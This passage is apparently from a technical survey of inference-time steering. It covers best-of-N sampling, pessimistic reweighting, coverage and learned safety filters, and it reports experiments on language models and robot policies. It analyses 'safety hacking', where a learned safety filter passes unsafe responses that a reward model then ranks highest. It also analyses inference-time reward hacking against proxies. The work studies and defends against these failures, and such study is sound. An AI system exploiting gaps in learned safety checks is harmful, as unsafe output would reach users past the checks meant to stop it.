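The square-root term accounts for errors in the proxy. Best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as it was under the original model, including responses that the proxy overrates. The proxy's average squared error over the returned responses can therefore be as high as Nε², and taking the square root converts this into a loss of quality. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the proxy greatly overrates at least one of them, and best-of-N favors such responses because it picks the one with the highest proxy score.

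Here is the trade-off for C = 100, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| N | Good responses missed (100/N) | Proxy errors (0.01 · √N) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The totals are rough upper bounds, so only how they scale with ε is informative. With the best N, the guarantee is proportional to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound for all algorithms is proportional to ε. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where no choice of N lets best-of-N do better than ε^(2/3).

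Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish four patterns in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. As N grows, true quality can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They conclude that true quality changes direction at most once, which would make the best N easy to find with a sample of true-quality labels. Their theorem is too general, because it allows any bounded measure of true quality. The conclusion holds for best-of-N if true quality has at most one peak or dip as the proxy score increases. If it has more, true quality can change direction more than once as N grows.

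For pass/fail constraints, the outlook for best-of-N is better than the general bound suggests. Huang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee that depends on the largest ratio between comparator and frozen policy instead of the average one. For most comparators the largest ratio is far bigger, but when the comparator is the frozen policy conditioned on feasibility, both are 1/β. The shortfall is then at most about

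R · exp(−βN) + √(N · ε²)

The exponential is almost exactly (1 − β)^N, the chance that no sample in the batch is feasible. With β = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and N = 300, the two parts are 0.05 and 0.17. When tuned well, best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee possible for any sample-and-evaluate algorithm.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) attributes the weakness of best-of-N to how Huang and colleagues measure error and success. Doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-N picks. Sriraman and Block instead measure error by how often the proxy ranks two typical responses in the wrong order, and success by how often an algorithm's response beats one from the frozen policy. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen, though too large an N still does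 harm.

This objection is reasonable for chat or creative writing, where people compare answers and quality has no numerical value. It matters less for safety constraints, where a response either passes or fails. Average reward and win rate are then equivalent, and both analyses favor a well-tuned best-of-N.

### Inference-Time Pessimism

In best-of-N, the number of samples controls both how much the system searches and how much it relies on the proxy. Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm, Inference-Time Pessimism, that controls the two separately by adding a second setting, here called κ, for how cautiously to treat high scores.

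1. Draw N responses from the frozen policy and score them with the proxy.
2. Find a cutoff λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/κ) over the batch is exactly 1.
3. Give each response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/κ), so that anything below the cutoff gets zero.
4. Go through a fresh batch, accepting each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

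Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. With κ = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.55 and the weights of the top two responses are 0.5 and 3.5. If these four were all the policy could produce, the algorithm would return the 0.9 response 87.5% of the time and the 0.6 response 12.5% of the time. With κ = 0.3, the cutoff drops to about 0.23, and the algorithm would return the 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 responses about 56%, 31% and 14% of the time. Best-of-N would pick the 0.9 response whenever it appeared in the batch.

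The weights grow in proportion to the score, so no response becomes more than about R/κ times as likely as before, no matter how many samples the operator draws. For best-of-N, the cap is N, so it rises as the operator draws more samples. With exponential weights, the cap can be as high as exp(R/κ), which is about 22,000 when R/κ is 10.

Once N is larger than about R/κ, times a logarithm, the shortfall is at most about

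√(C · ε²) + κ · C + ε²/κ

Choosing κ = ε/√C makes all three parts equal to √(C · ε²). This matches the lower bound apart from a constant factor, so no algorithm with the same access can do much better in the worst case. The guarantee also doesn't weaken as N grows. For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.1 before constants, compared with about 0.4 for best-of-N in the table above.

But the algorithm needs coverage as much as best-of-N does. If β is 0.0001, C is 10,000, and if ε is 0.01, the guarantee only limits the shortfall to about 1, which is the whole scale. Pessimism protects the operator from overrated responses but can't supply good ones that the policy hardly ever produces. The ideal κ also depends on C and ε, which the operator usually doesn't know.

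If the algorithm accepts nothing in step 4, it returns one more sample from the frozen policy without checking it. That is harmless in a study of average quality, but under a hard safety constraint the operator would need to replace this step with a fallback that satisfies the constraint, such as refusing.

### The comparison on math problems

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on several tests, including GSM8K, which has about 1,000 grade-school math word problems in its test set. They used four scoring models of increasing size as proxies. Best-of-N always used 8,192 samples. Inference-Time Pessimism had the same budget and used the best κ they found. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percent, relative to a single sample from the frozen model.

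| Proxy | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With OASST, the smallest proxy, 8,192 samples made the answers worse than a single sample did, and pessimism prevented the damage. With the strongest proxy, there was little damage to prevent, and best-of-N did better, by a wide margin for Mistral-7B. The comparison is somewhat unfair to best-of-N, because N was fixed at a very large value while the pessimistic method's setting was tuned. Huang and colleagues report that the methods perform similarly when N is tuned too. They attribute this to scoring answers as right or wrong, which makes the largest and the average ratio coincide. Many safety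 constraints are also scored this way, so operators may gain more from a better checker and a sensible N than from a more complex selection rule.

### The coverage profile

The coverage coefficient is an average, and a few extreme cases can dominate it. If β is 0.5 for 99 prompts and one in a billion for the hundredth, the average of 1/β is about ten million, although best-of-10 would work for almost every prompt. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a measure that handles such cases better. Their coverage profile is the share of the comparator's responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the comparator does:

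Cov_N = probability, over prompts and the comparator's responses, that π*(y)/π(y) ≥ N

A lower profile is better. For a comparator conditioned on feasibility, the ratio is 1/β for every response to a given prompt, so the profile at N is the share of prompts where β is 1/N or less. In the example with 100 prompts, the profile is 1% at N = 10 and still 1% at N = 1,000,000.

Chen and colleagues prove that this number largely determines whether best-of-N succeeds when the score is exact and runs from 0 to 1. If Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M · log(1/δ) samples bring the shortfall down to Cov_M + δ. For every N, there is also a task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. Like the lower bound above, this result shows only that such a task exists, and the task an operator cares about may be easier. In most cases, the profile can't be measured directly because that requires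 the comparator's probabilities.

Developers usually monitor a different number, cross-entropy, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. It equals the relative entropy between the data and the model, plus a constant that depends only on the data. Relative entropy is the average of log(π*/π), with the data distribution as the comparator π*, while the profile measures how often the same quantity is large. The average can change very little even when a rare behavior becomes much less likely. Suppose that 0.1% of the data shows route B, and the model's probability for it falls from 0.001 to 0.00001. The relative entropy rises by less than 0.004, which is easy to miss, but best-of-N now needs 100 times as many samples to find route B.

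Relative entropy can also greatly overestimate the number of samples needed. Chen and colleagues show that, when the relative entropy is KL, about exp(KL/δ) samples are enough to keep the shortfall to δ. With β = 0.01 for every prompt, KL is 4.6, and the formula gives about 10^20 samples for a shortfall of 0.1. The actual number is 230. The overestimate is even larger for long responses, because relative entropy adds up over tokens. In one of their experiments, relative entropy grew in proportion to the length of the response while the coverage profile stayed about the same.

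Their graph-reasoning experiment shows that coverage can get worse while relative entropy improves. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find a path through a layered graph. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. A rule based on odd and even numbers picked that path in 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule picked it in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell which rule applied, but the model couldn't learn to work it out. Relative entropy kept falling during training, but coverage and the success rate of best-of-N improved at first and then got worse. The best version of the model came from the middle of training, when it handled both kinds of graph about equally well. The coverage profile predicted success better than relative entropy did for large N, and about equally well for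 small N.

The conflict is easy to see in a simplified version of the task, where a model can't detect which rule applies and can only vary how often it follows each.

| How often the model follows each rule | Cross-entropy | Success with 1 sample | Success with 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

The model that matches the data has lower cross-entropy and is the better choice for drawing a single sample, but best-of-8 works better with the model that hedges. If a new constraint then requires the minority rule everywhere, β is 0.5 for the hedging model and 0.1 for the model that matches the data.

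Chen and colleagues show that a model can get better by the usual training measure while becoming harder to steer by selection. They built their task to produce this conflict, so the result doesn't measure how often large models lose coverage in the same way.

### Which kinds of steering the theorems cover

These results apply when an operator draws samples from a fixed distribution and selects or reweights them, either as whole responses or token by token.

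Searching over a robot policy's noise input is an intermediate case. The search can only find actions that some noise input produces, but the N-fold cap doesn't apply, and a good optimizer may find a one-in-a-million action in a few steps.

The theorems don't apply to changes to the prompt or the activations, or to edits by a safety filter, because none of these is confined to samples from π. Huang and colleagues treat the policy as a black box and suggest that future work could use its internals, such as the model's learned representations. So even if selection provably needs a million samples, another method might still steer the model. The results also cover only a single response, not a robot's whole series of actions.

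If an operator combines several methods, the bounds apply to the distribution the samples finally come from. For example, if a better prompt raises β from 0.0001 to 0.05, the coverage coefficient falls from 10,000 to 20, and the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of at least one feasible response falls from about 30,000 to 59.

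## What happens when the safety check is itself learned

No program can check exactly whether a chatbot's answer would help someone commit a crime, so operators usually train a second model to estimate how safe each answer is. That model makes mistakes, and the chance of at least one mistake rises as the system samples more answers.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze a common way of combining such a model with best-of-N. In this pipeline, constrained best-of-N, the system does the following:

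1. Draw N independent responses from the frozen model.
2. Drop every response whose learned safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, is below a threshold b.
3. Return the survivor with the highest score from a separate reward model, or abstain if nothing survives.

The pipeline can fail in two stages. First, the safety model may accept some unsafe responses, which Wachi and colleagues call contamination. Amplification occurs if the reward model then scores these responses higher than the accepted safe ones, so that the system returns them more often than their share of accepted responses would suggest. Wachi and colleagues use "safety hacking" to mean returning an unsafe response that passed the learned check, even if no model was trying to fool the check.

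### How rare errors can win

Pick any bar on the reward model's scale. Let a be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the check and scores above the bar, and let u be the same probability for an unsafe sample. The probability of safety hacking is then at least

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N

and at most

1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − a − u)^N

The lower bound is the chance that at least one unsafe survivor meets the threshold and no safe one does. The upper bound is one minus the chance that at least one safe survivor meets the threshold and no unsafe one does.

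Suppose a system draws N samples and returns the highest-scoring one that passes the check. If 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the check and score higher than any safe response, the system returns an unsafe response with a probability of at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. If instead 5% of samples are safe, pass the check and score above some threshold, and only 0.05% are unsafe, pass the check and score above it, the probability at N = 100 is at most about 0.05.

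Safety hacking becomes certain as N grows if unsafe responses dominate the very highest scores. More precisely, there must be a score threshold that rises with N so that the expected number of safe survivors above it, N · a, falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N · u, grows without limit. This happens, for example, if the reward model's errors follow a bell curve that is wider for unsafe responses than for safe ones and true quality is bounded. The result holds however rare unsafe survivors are, as long as there are some.

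This can happen even when the check is accurate on average. For example, a model might have only two possible responses, a safe one and an unsafe one that it gives 0.1% of the time. The unsafe response barely passes the check at b = 0.5 and gets a slightly higher reward score than the safe one. The check's root-mean-square error is only 0.016, yet with 3,000 samples the system returns the unsafe response 95% of the time.

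### When safe responses are rare

Contamination depends heavily on coverage. Let q be the share of the frozen model's responses that pass the check, and κ the unsafe share of those that pass. (The κ in the previous section was something else, the caution setting of Inference-Time Pessimism.) As before, let ε² be the average squared error, here of the safety score, counting safe as 1 and unsafe as 0. An unsafe response that passes has a score of at least b where it should have 0, so its squared error is at least b². Such responses can therefore make up at most ε²/b² of everything the model produces. Dividing by q gives the bound that Wachi and colleagues prove:

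κ ≤ ε²/(b²q)

With ε = 0.05 and b = 0.5, at most 1% of all responses are unsafe and pass the check. If half of all responses pass, κ is at most 0.02, and if a tenth pass, it is at most 0.1. If only 1% pass, the bound is 1, so every response that passes could be unsafe.

This is a worst case, but the picture is similar for an ordinary check. Suppose the check accepts every safe response and wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies solutions to math problems, uses Bayes' rule to derive the share of errors among accepted samples. In the notation used here, it is

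κ = 0.01 · (1 − β) / (β + 0.01 · (1 − β))

| Feasible fraction β | Share that passes, q | Unsafe share of those that pass, κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 91% |

Where safe behavior is rare, most of the responses that pass the check may be unsafe. At β = 0.001, a batch of 1,000 contains on average one safe response and ten unsafe ones that pass. Drawing more samples doesn't change these proportions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves for imperfect checks in general that if the system picks at random from the responses that pass, its success rate levels off at the share of them that are safe. Here that share is 9%.

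Raising β therefore also makes the same check more trustworthy. If a better prompt raised β from 0.001 to 0.1, the unsafe share of survivors would fall from 91% to 8%, provided the check still wrongly accepted 1% of unsafe responses. That error rate may not hold, because it depends on the responses being checked. In Iyengar's data, the same programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o.

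Real safety models are far less accurate than the one in these examples. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the average squared error of 13 safety models on seven benchmarks. The paper's own model had the lowest error, at 0.085. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an error of 0.098, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.31. With that ε, b = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the bound on κ is 0.79. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would lower the bound to 0.22 if q stayed the same, but a stricter threshold usually also rejects more safe responses. The benchmarks may be harder to classify than a typical model's own output, so an operator would need to measure ε on the frozen model's responses.

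### Experiments with a toy problem and a language model

Wachi and colleagues first simulated a problem with three kinds of responses. Safe responses that pass the check make up 39% of samples, unsafe ones that pass make up 1%, and the check correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe responses have a true quality of 0.8, and the unsafe ones that pass have a true quality of 0.2. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the safe responses and 1.0 for the unsafe ones that pass.

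As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking with constrained best-of-N rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. A batch of 8,192 contains about 3,200 safe responses, and the best of these typically scores about 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe responses pass the safety check, but their scores vary so much more that the best one typically reaches 2.6. When the errors had the same spread for both groups, safety hacking disappeared by N = 32. Picking at random from the responses that passed kept the rate near 2.5% at every N.

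For the language-model experiment, they took 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses with a threshold of 0.95, and a reward model called Beaver ranked the survivors. A separate classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, stood in for the truth about which responses were unsafe. They then repeated the experiment with a different reward model, Skywork, and with a different filter, ShieldGemma. The table shows how often the returned response was unsafe, and splits the rate at N = 256 by cause. (Small mismatches are due to rounding.)

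| Filter and reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe survivor | Unsafe survivor outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With 256 samples, at least one safe response nearly always passed the filter, so most of the remaining failures came from how the reward model ranked the responses. When a different reward model ranked the same responses after the same filter, failures fell instead of rising. Beaver's developers trained the original reward model on judgments of helpfulness, and an answer that complies with a harmful request may look more helpful than a refusal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly reports that best-of-N can keep improving correctness when correct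 responses dominate the highest scores.

The amplification here is real but modest, far from the certainty of the toy problem. Some of the apparent failures may also be mistakes by the HarmBench classifier. More importantly, the experiment doesn't test the case where safe behavior is rare. About 83% of responses passed Llama Guard on a separate set of calibration prompts, and most of those that passed were safe. For q = 0.83, b = 0.95 and the squared error that Lek and colleagues measured, the bound is κ ≤ 0.13, and the observed share was 9.1%. The claim that survivors may be mostly errors when β is tiny therefore rests on the arithmetic above.

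### What coverage control limits

One response to amplification is to limit how far the final choice can depart from a random pick among the survivors. Wachi and colleagues propose a method called constrained pessimistic sampling. It first clips the reward scores to a fixed range, so that no extreme score can dominate, and then applies the weighting rule of Inference-Time Pessimism to the survivors only.

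Let C be the coverage coefficient of the final choice relative to the survivors, so that C = 1 means picking one at random. For any selection method, the probability of returning an unsafe response is then at most

κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

For constrained pessimistic sampling, C is at most 1 + R/η, where R is the width of the clipped range and η is the caution setting. Neither depends on N, so more samples don't weaken this guarantee either. In the toy problem, R was 4 and η was 1, which limits C to 5 and the rate of safety hacking to 34%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With a less cautious setting, η = 0.02, the rate rose to 15% at N = 8,192.

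The method can't remove unsafe responses that pass the check. Even at C = 1, the system returns an unsafe response with probability κ. If κ is 0.5, the bound reaches 1 at C = 2. The method's caution also limits how much it benefits from a good ranking. With Skywork and 256 samples, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-N.

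### Exact checks, abstention and small batches

An operator can avoid parts of this problem by using an exact check, because κ is then zero and there is nothing to amplify. Some robots have exact safety certificates. For a chatbot, a program can check whether an answer contains a particular account number, but it can't as easily check whether the answer reveals the number through a riddle.

Abstaining when no response passes the check is sensible, but it does not stop unsafe responses that do pass. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee that a set of outputs contains an acceptable one from a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. For safety, the operator needs the limit on the error rate. *C-SafeGen* (2026) derives upper bounds on the risk of unsafe output, using methods that assume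 exchangeability, which roughly means that future cases resemble those used for calibration. A new type of jailbreak could break that assumption.

Small batches limit amplification of the check's errors. Iyengar shows that if the system draws N samples and picks at random among those the check accepts, false acceptances lower its success rate by at most N times the false-acceptance rate. With five samples and a rate of 1%, that is at most five percentage points. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds that if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of samples is five or fewer for all four models tested, even ignoring the compute used for sampling. If wrong answers do enough harm, it is best not to answer.

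But a small batch doesn't help much when safe responses are rare. With β = 0.001, ten samples and the same 1% error rate as before, a system that picks at random from the responses that pass the check abstains about 90% of the time, returns an unsafe response 9.5% of the time and returns a safe one only 1% of the time.

Running more checks may not help either, because different checks often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges made almost no difference on MATH-500, but it raised success by 4.8 points at N = 64 on GPQA, a set of science questions.

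### Safety as an average cost

Instead of filtering responses, an operator can score them for harm and limit the average score. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* picks the response with the highest value of r − λc, where r is a learned reward, c is a learned harm score and λ is the weight on harm. Raising λ lowers the average harm score, so a simple search on a calibration set can find the smallest λ that keeps the average within the limit.

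This lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, which a hard filter is meant to prevent. Suppose the budget is an average cost of at most −4, and harmless responses cost −6 and harmful ones +5. A system that gives a harmful response one time in ten has an average cost of −4.9 and meets the budget. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) tested whether best-of-N with this kind of penalty kept each response within a cost limit, and found that it could fail to do so even when the average cost was reasonable.

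The learned cost is still a proxy, and picking low-cost responses favors those whose harm it underestimates. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, its harmlessness ratings barely changed with λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if part of the drop in learned cost reflected no real reduction in harm.

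Coverage limits this approach too, as the results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B show:

| Budget for average cost | λ needed | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

At a budget of −4.5, the penalty is so large that helpfulness hardly affects the choice. At −5, no penalty is large enough to meet the budget, because the frozen model gives too few responses with a cost that low.

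## Experiments with frozen control and robot policies

A program can often check a robot's constraint directly, by comparing positions with a map or adding up the effort used so far. Errors in learned safety checks therefore affect experiments with controllers less. When steering fails in these experiments, it is usually because the frozen policy doesn't produce the required action or because the robot can't continue after taking it.

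### Multiplying a frozen policy by a second one

Hossain and colleagues worked with simulated walking, hopping and running bodies. They multiplied a frozen policy π by a second policy ρ, which they had trained to favor a new goal g:

π′(a | s, g) ∝ π(a | s)^α · ρ(a | s, g)^(1 − α)

At α = 1 the frozen policy acts alone, and a smaller α gives the second policy more influence. Both policies were Gaussian, so their product is also Gaussian. In each dimension, its mean is a weighted average of the two policies' means, with weights proportional to α/σ_π² and (1 − α)/σ_ρ², where σ_π and σ_ρ are the standard deviations of the frozen and second policies.

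Each goal was a different weighting of the reward's terms for forward speed, low effort and staying upright. No action could violate such a goal, so the experiment tests steering toward a new preference rather than a safety constraint. It covered four environments and three goals, or 12 combinations, in 3,900 episodes. Steering helped in four combinations, made no clear difference in five and hurt in three. The gains ranged from 55 to 144 points of return, and the losses were 291, 878 and 2,030 points. All three losses occurred under the goal that emphasized speed, where the frozen policy was already close to its top speed. These figures use the best steering setting found for each combination, so they probably favor steering slightly too much.

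The results were worse when the training data came from half-trained and expert policies. At α = 0.9, where the frozen policy has nine times the exponent of the second policy, steering hurt performance in all nine combinations. On one walking task, return fell from 4,920 to 78. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the frozen policy already performing about as well as it can, which leaves steering nothing to improve. Another possible cause is the formula for the mean, which gives the two policies equal weight even at α = 0.9 if the second policy's standard deviation is a third of the frozen policy's.

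The product protects best against a second policy that is useless and widely spread. With a random second policy, the product scored about 1,500, compared with 1,411 for the frozen policy and 86 for the second policy alone. With a trained second policy whose weights had been disturbed by noise, the product scored 640.

The frozen policy and every steering rule scored zero in the maze tasks. The second policy presumably wasn't competent either, because a small α would have let a competent policy take over.

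### Changing a cost limit after training

Changing the limit on a cost used in training comes closer to imposing a new safety constraint. In *SaFormer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on logged movements of simulated robots, with the total torque of each run as its cost. The model takes the cost limit as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. At every step, the model proposes a batch of actions, a second network predicts their long-run cost, and the system picks the most promising action whose predicted cost is within the remaining limit.

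On three datasets for a running robot, this met 11 of 12 limits that lay within the range of the data. The exception was the strictest limit on the smallest dataset, which had only 202 runs. Zhang and colleagues then removed all runs with a cost below 3,928 from that dataset and tested five limits between 3,700 and 3,900. The model missed all five. Its average cost fell only from 4,164 to 4,046 as the limit became stricter.

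After fine-tuning on 200 new runs, the model met all of the cost limits, with average costs between 3,656 and 3,837. To collect these runs, Zhang and colleagues set the model's target costs lower than they needed, added the resulting runs to the dataset with their true costs, and trained again. This worked because the model could already produce somewhat lower-cost runs when given a lower target. The procedure also roughly doubled the dataset and changed the weights, so the result is evidence for further training rather than for steering.

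In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) prepared for unknown cost limits by training two policies, one to maximize reward and one to minimize cost. At each step, their system (CAPS) estimates the future cost of each policy's action and adds the cost so far. It takes the action with the higher expected reward among those whose total is within the limit. If neither is within the limit, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost.

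With its better training algorithm, CAPS met the limits on 34 of 38 benchmark tasks on average. The next table compares CAPS under increasingly strict limits with an earlier transformer that takes the limit as an input. The first number in each pair is the limit for two groups of tasks, and the second is the limit for a harder group.

| Cost limits | Tasks within the limit, CAPS | Tasks within the limit, earlier transformer |
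|---|---|---|
| 40 / 80 | 33 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| 20 / 40 | 33 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 10 / 20 | 28 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 5 / 10 | 18 of 38 | 11 of 38 |

Chemingui and colleagues point out that the benchmark's designers intended it for higher limits. At the lowest limits, the data probably contain few runs that are both low-cost and successful enough to learn from, though errors in the estimated cost would have a similar effect. Chemingui and colleagues' proof that CAPS stays near the limit, or near the lowest achievable cost if the limit is impossible to meet, assumes perfect cost estimates.

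CAPS can adapt because its designers added a cautious policy to the repertoire before anyone needed it. This works if the designers know which cost will matter. A policy trained to save battery power would help little under a new rule about noise.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) met the safety limit on 35 of 38 tasks in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They discard every run above the limit and relabel the others as if each had started with the full budget. For a limit of 20, a run with a total safety cost of 12 gets 8 added to its remaining cost at every step. The model can then learn from all safe runs instead of only those that nearly used up the budget. But the operator has to choose the limit before training, so this score is little evidence of how well the model would adapt to a new limit.

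*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) keeps the model's weights frozen. A transformer generates several possible trajectories from the starting state, and the system adds those that meet a stability condition to the model's prompt. The paper reports lower cost and fewer failures on two groups of simulated tasks. The first selection step favors trajectories that avoid states and actions with a low estimated probability. This should keep the robot away from unfamiliar situations, but it could make it harder to meet a new constraint that requires a rare behavior.

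### Sample, certify, rank

Moroncelli and Roveda studied constraints that were entirely absent from training, such as new obstacles. Their frozen policies are diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of commands called a chunk. At each decision their method, CAST, does the following:

1. Draw N chunks from the frozen policy, usually eight.
2. Predict where each chunk would take the robot, and certify it if the robot would keep enough distance from every hazard, with margins for prediction errors.
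3. Execute the certified chunk with the highest score from a critic, here a set of five small networks that predict whether the robot will complete its task.
4. If no chunk passes, use a fallback, such as a safety filter's correction or braking.

For a limit on average effort, the system certifies a chunk if the effort so far plus the chunk's effort stays within the budget. Moroncelli and Roveda trained the critic on runs of the frozen policy before choosing any constraint.

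This is similar to the constrained best-of-N pipeline for language models, but with a much better check. If the prediction errors stay within the margins, a certified chunk satisfies the constraint no matter how bad the critic is, though a poor critic can still make the robot fail its task.

CAST also keeps the robot close to what the frozen policy would do. A cap like the one for best-of-N applies: when the batch contains a certified chunk, selection can make no set of chunks more than N/p_N times as likely as before, where p_N is the availability. It follows that

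KL(executed chunk ‖ frozen policy) ≤ log(1/β) + log(N · β/p_N) ≤ log(1/β) + log N

The constraint makes the log(1/β) term unavoidable, and the rest is the most that ranking can add. With β = 0.5 and N = 8, the two parts are 0.69 and 1.39. With β = 0.01, they are 4.61 and 0.03. Ranking can add little in the second case because a batch of eight rarely contains more than one certified chunk.

No such bound holds for a filter that projects actions onto the edge of the allowed set. Suppose the filter moves every forbidden position to the nearest point on the border of a keep-out zone. The border has no area, so a policy with a smooth density has zero probability of landing exactly on it. The filter puts the robot there whenever the policy proposes a forbidden position, so the relative entropy is infinite.

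This is true even if the filter moves the robot by only a millimeter, so infinite relative entropy doesn't mean the edit is harmful. Whether it is harmful depends on whether the frozen policy can still complete the task from where the edit leaves the robot.

### New constraints on a pick-and-place task

In the main manipulation test, a simulated arm had to move a can to a bin. The table shows how often it succeeded without violating the constraint, in 200 episodes each. In the column "rank, then filter", the system picked the chunk with the highest critic score and edited it if necessary.

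| New constraint | Frozen policy | Safety filter | Certified, unranked | Rank, then filter | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | 34% | 61% | 60% | 89% | 89% |
| Fast obstacle | 28% | 49% | 53% | 81% | 85% |
| Effort budget | 0% | 37% | 39% | 46% | 70% |
| Ceiling and wall | 8% | 47% | 47% | 72% | 79% |
| Pillar | 17% | 53% | 49% | 86% | 86% |

Without the critic, selecting certified chunks did about as well as editing them. Most of CAST's advantage comes from the critic, which improves the policy even without a constraint. In that setting, the frozen policy completed the task in 56% of episodes, and picking the chunk the critic scored highest out of eight raised this to 91%. The gain disappeared when Moroncelli and Roveda shuffled the critic's scores. The obstacle results therefore mainly show that steering can keep a robot safe without losing the benefit of ranking chunks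 well.

The effort budget is more informative about selection itself. The filter in the table caps the effort of every chunk, which is stricter than necessary because the budget limits only the average. In a separate comparison with a fairer filter, which scales chunks down only as far as the average budget requires, success was 46% for the filter and 71% for CAST. With a much tighter budget, it was 26% for the filter, 16% for ranking first and 53% for CAST. When the filter scales a chunk down a lot, it produces a movement the policy never learned to continue from, whereas CAST looks for a low-effort movement among those the policy can already produce.

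With a moving obstacle, CAST's success rate rose from 87% of episodes when it drew two samples to 89% with four, then fell to 77% with 32. A larger batch gives the critic more chances to overrate a bad chunk, as in best-of-N with a learned score.

The benefit of ranking also depends on how much the certified chunks differ in value. If their values have standard deviation σ, the expected gain at one decision is at most σ · √((N − 1)/2). For a policy that used only camera images, the chunks were so similar in value that even a perfect critic choosing the best of eight would have added just 0.013 to the expected success rate, compared with 0.051 for the policy in the table.

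### When the policy has committed to a blocked route

When a keep-out zone blocked one of the wheeled robot's two learned routes, certifying one chunk at a time sometimes led the robot into a dead end, and CAST reached the goal in 81% of episodes.

Success fell as the number of samples grew, to 37% with 256 samples and 14% with 1,024. The critic had learned from runs without the zone, so it sometimes scored a blocked route higher than an open one.

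Moroncelli and Roveda give a simplified example. Suppose the policy picks each route half of the time and the critic always scores the blocked one higher. With one sample, the robot takes the open route with probability 0.5. With eight samples, it does so only if all eight take the open route, which happens with probability 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. In the experiment, success fell more slowly than this, so the real critic can't have scored the blocked route higher that consistently.

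CAST-V, a variant of the method, adds a viability test to the selection rule. For each certified chunk, it simulates four continuations with the frozen policy. A continuation is viable if the policy keeps producing certified chunks for the next eight decisions (3.2 seconds) or reaches the goal first. CAST-V then executes the chunk with the highest critic score among those with at least two viable continuations.

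Success rose to 99%, using at most 1,032 policy samples per decision. With about that many samples, plain CAST had succeeded in only 14% of episodes. Looking four decisions ahead instead of eight gave 80% success, no better than plain CAST, presumably because the robot commits to a route before a dead end appears in the simulation. Using viability alone, without the critic, also gave 99%.

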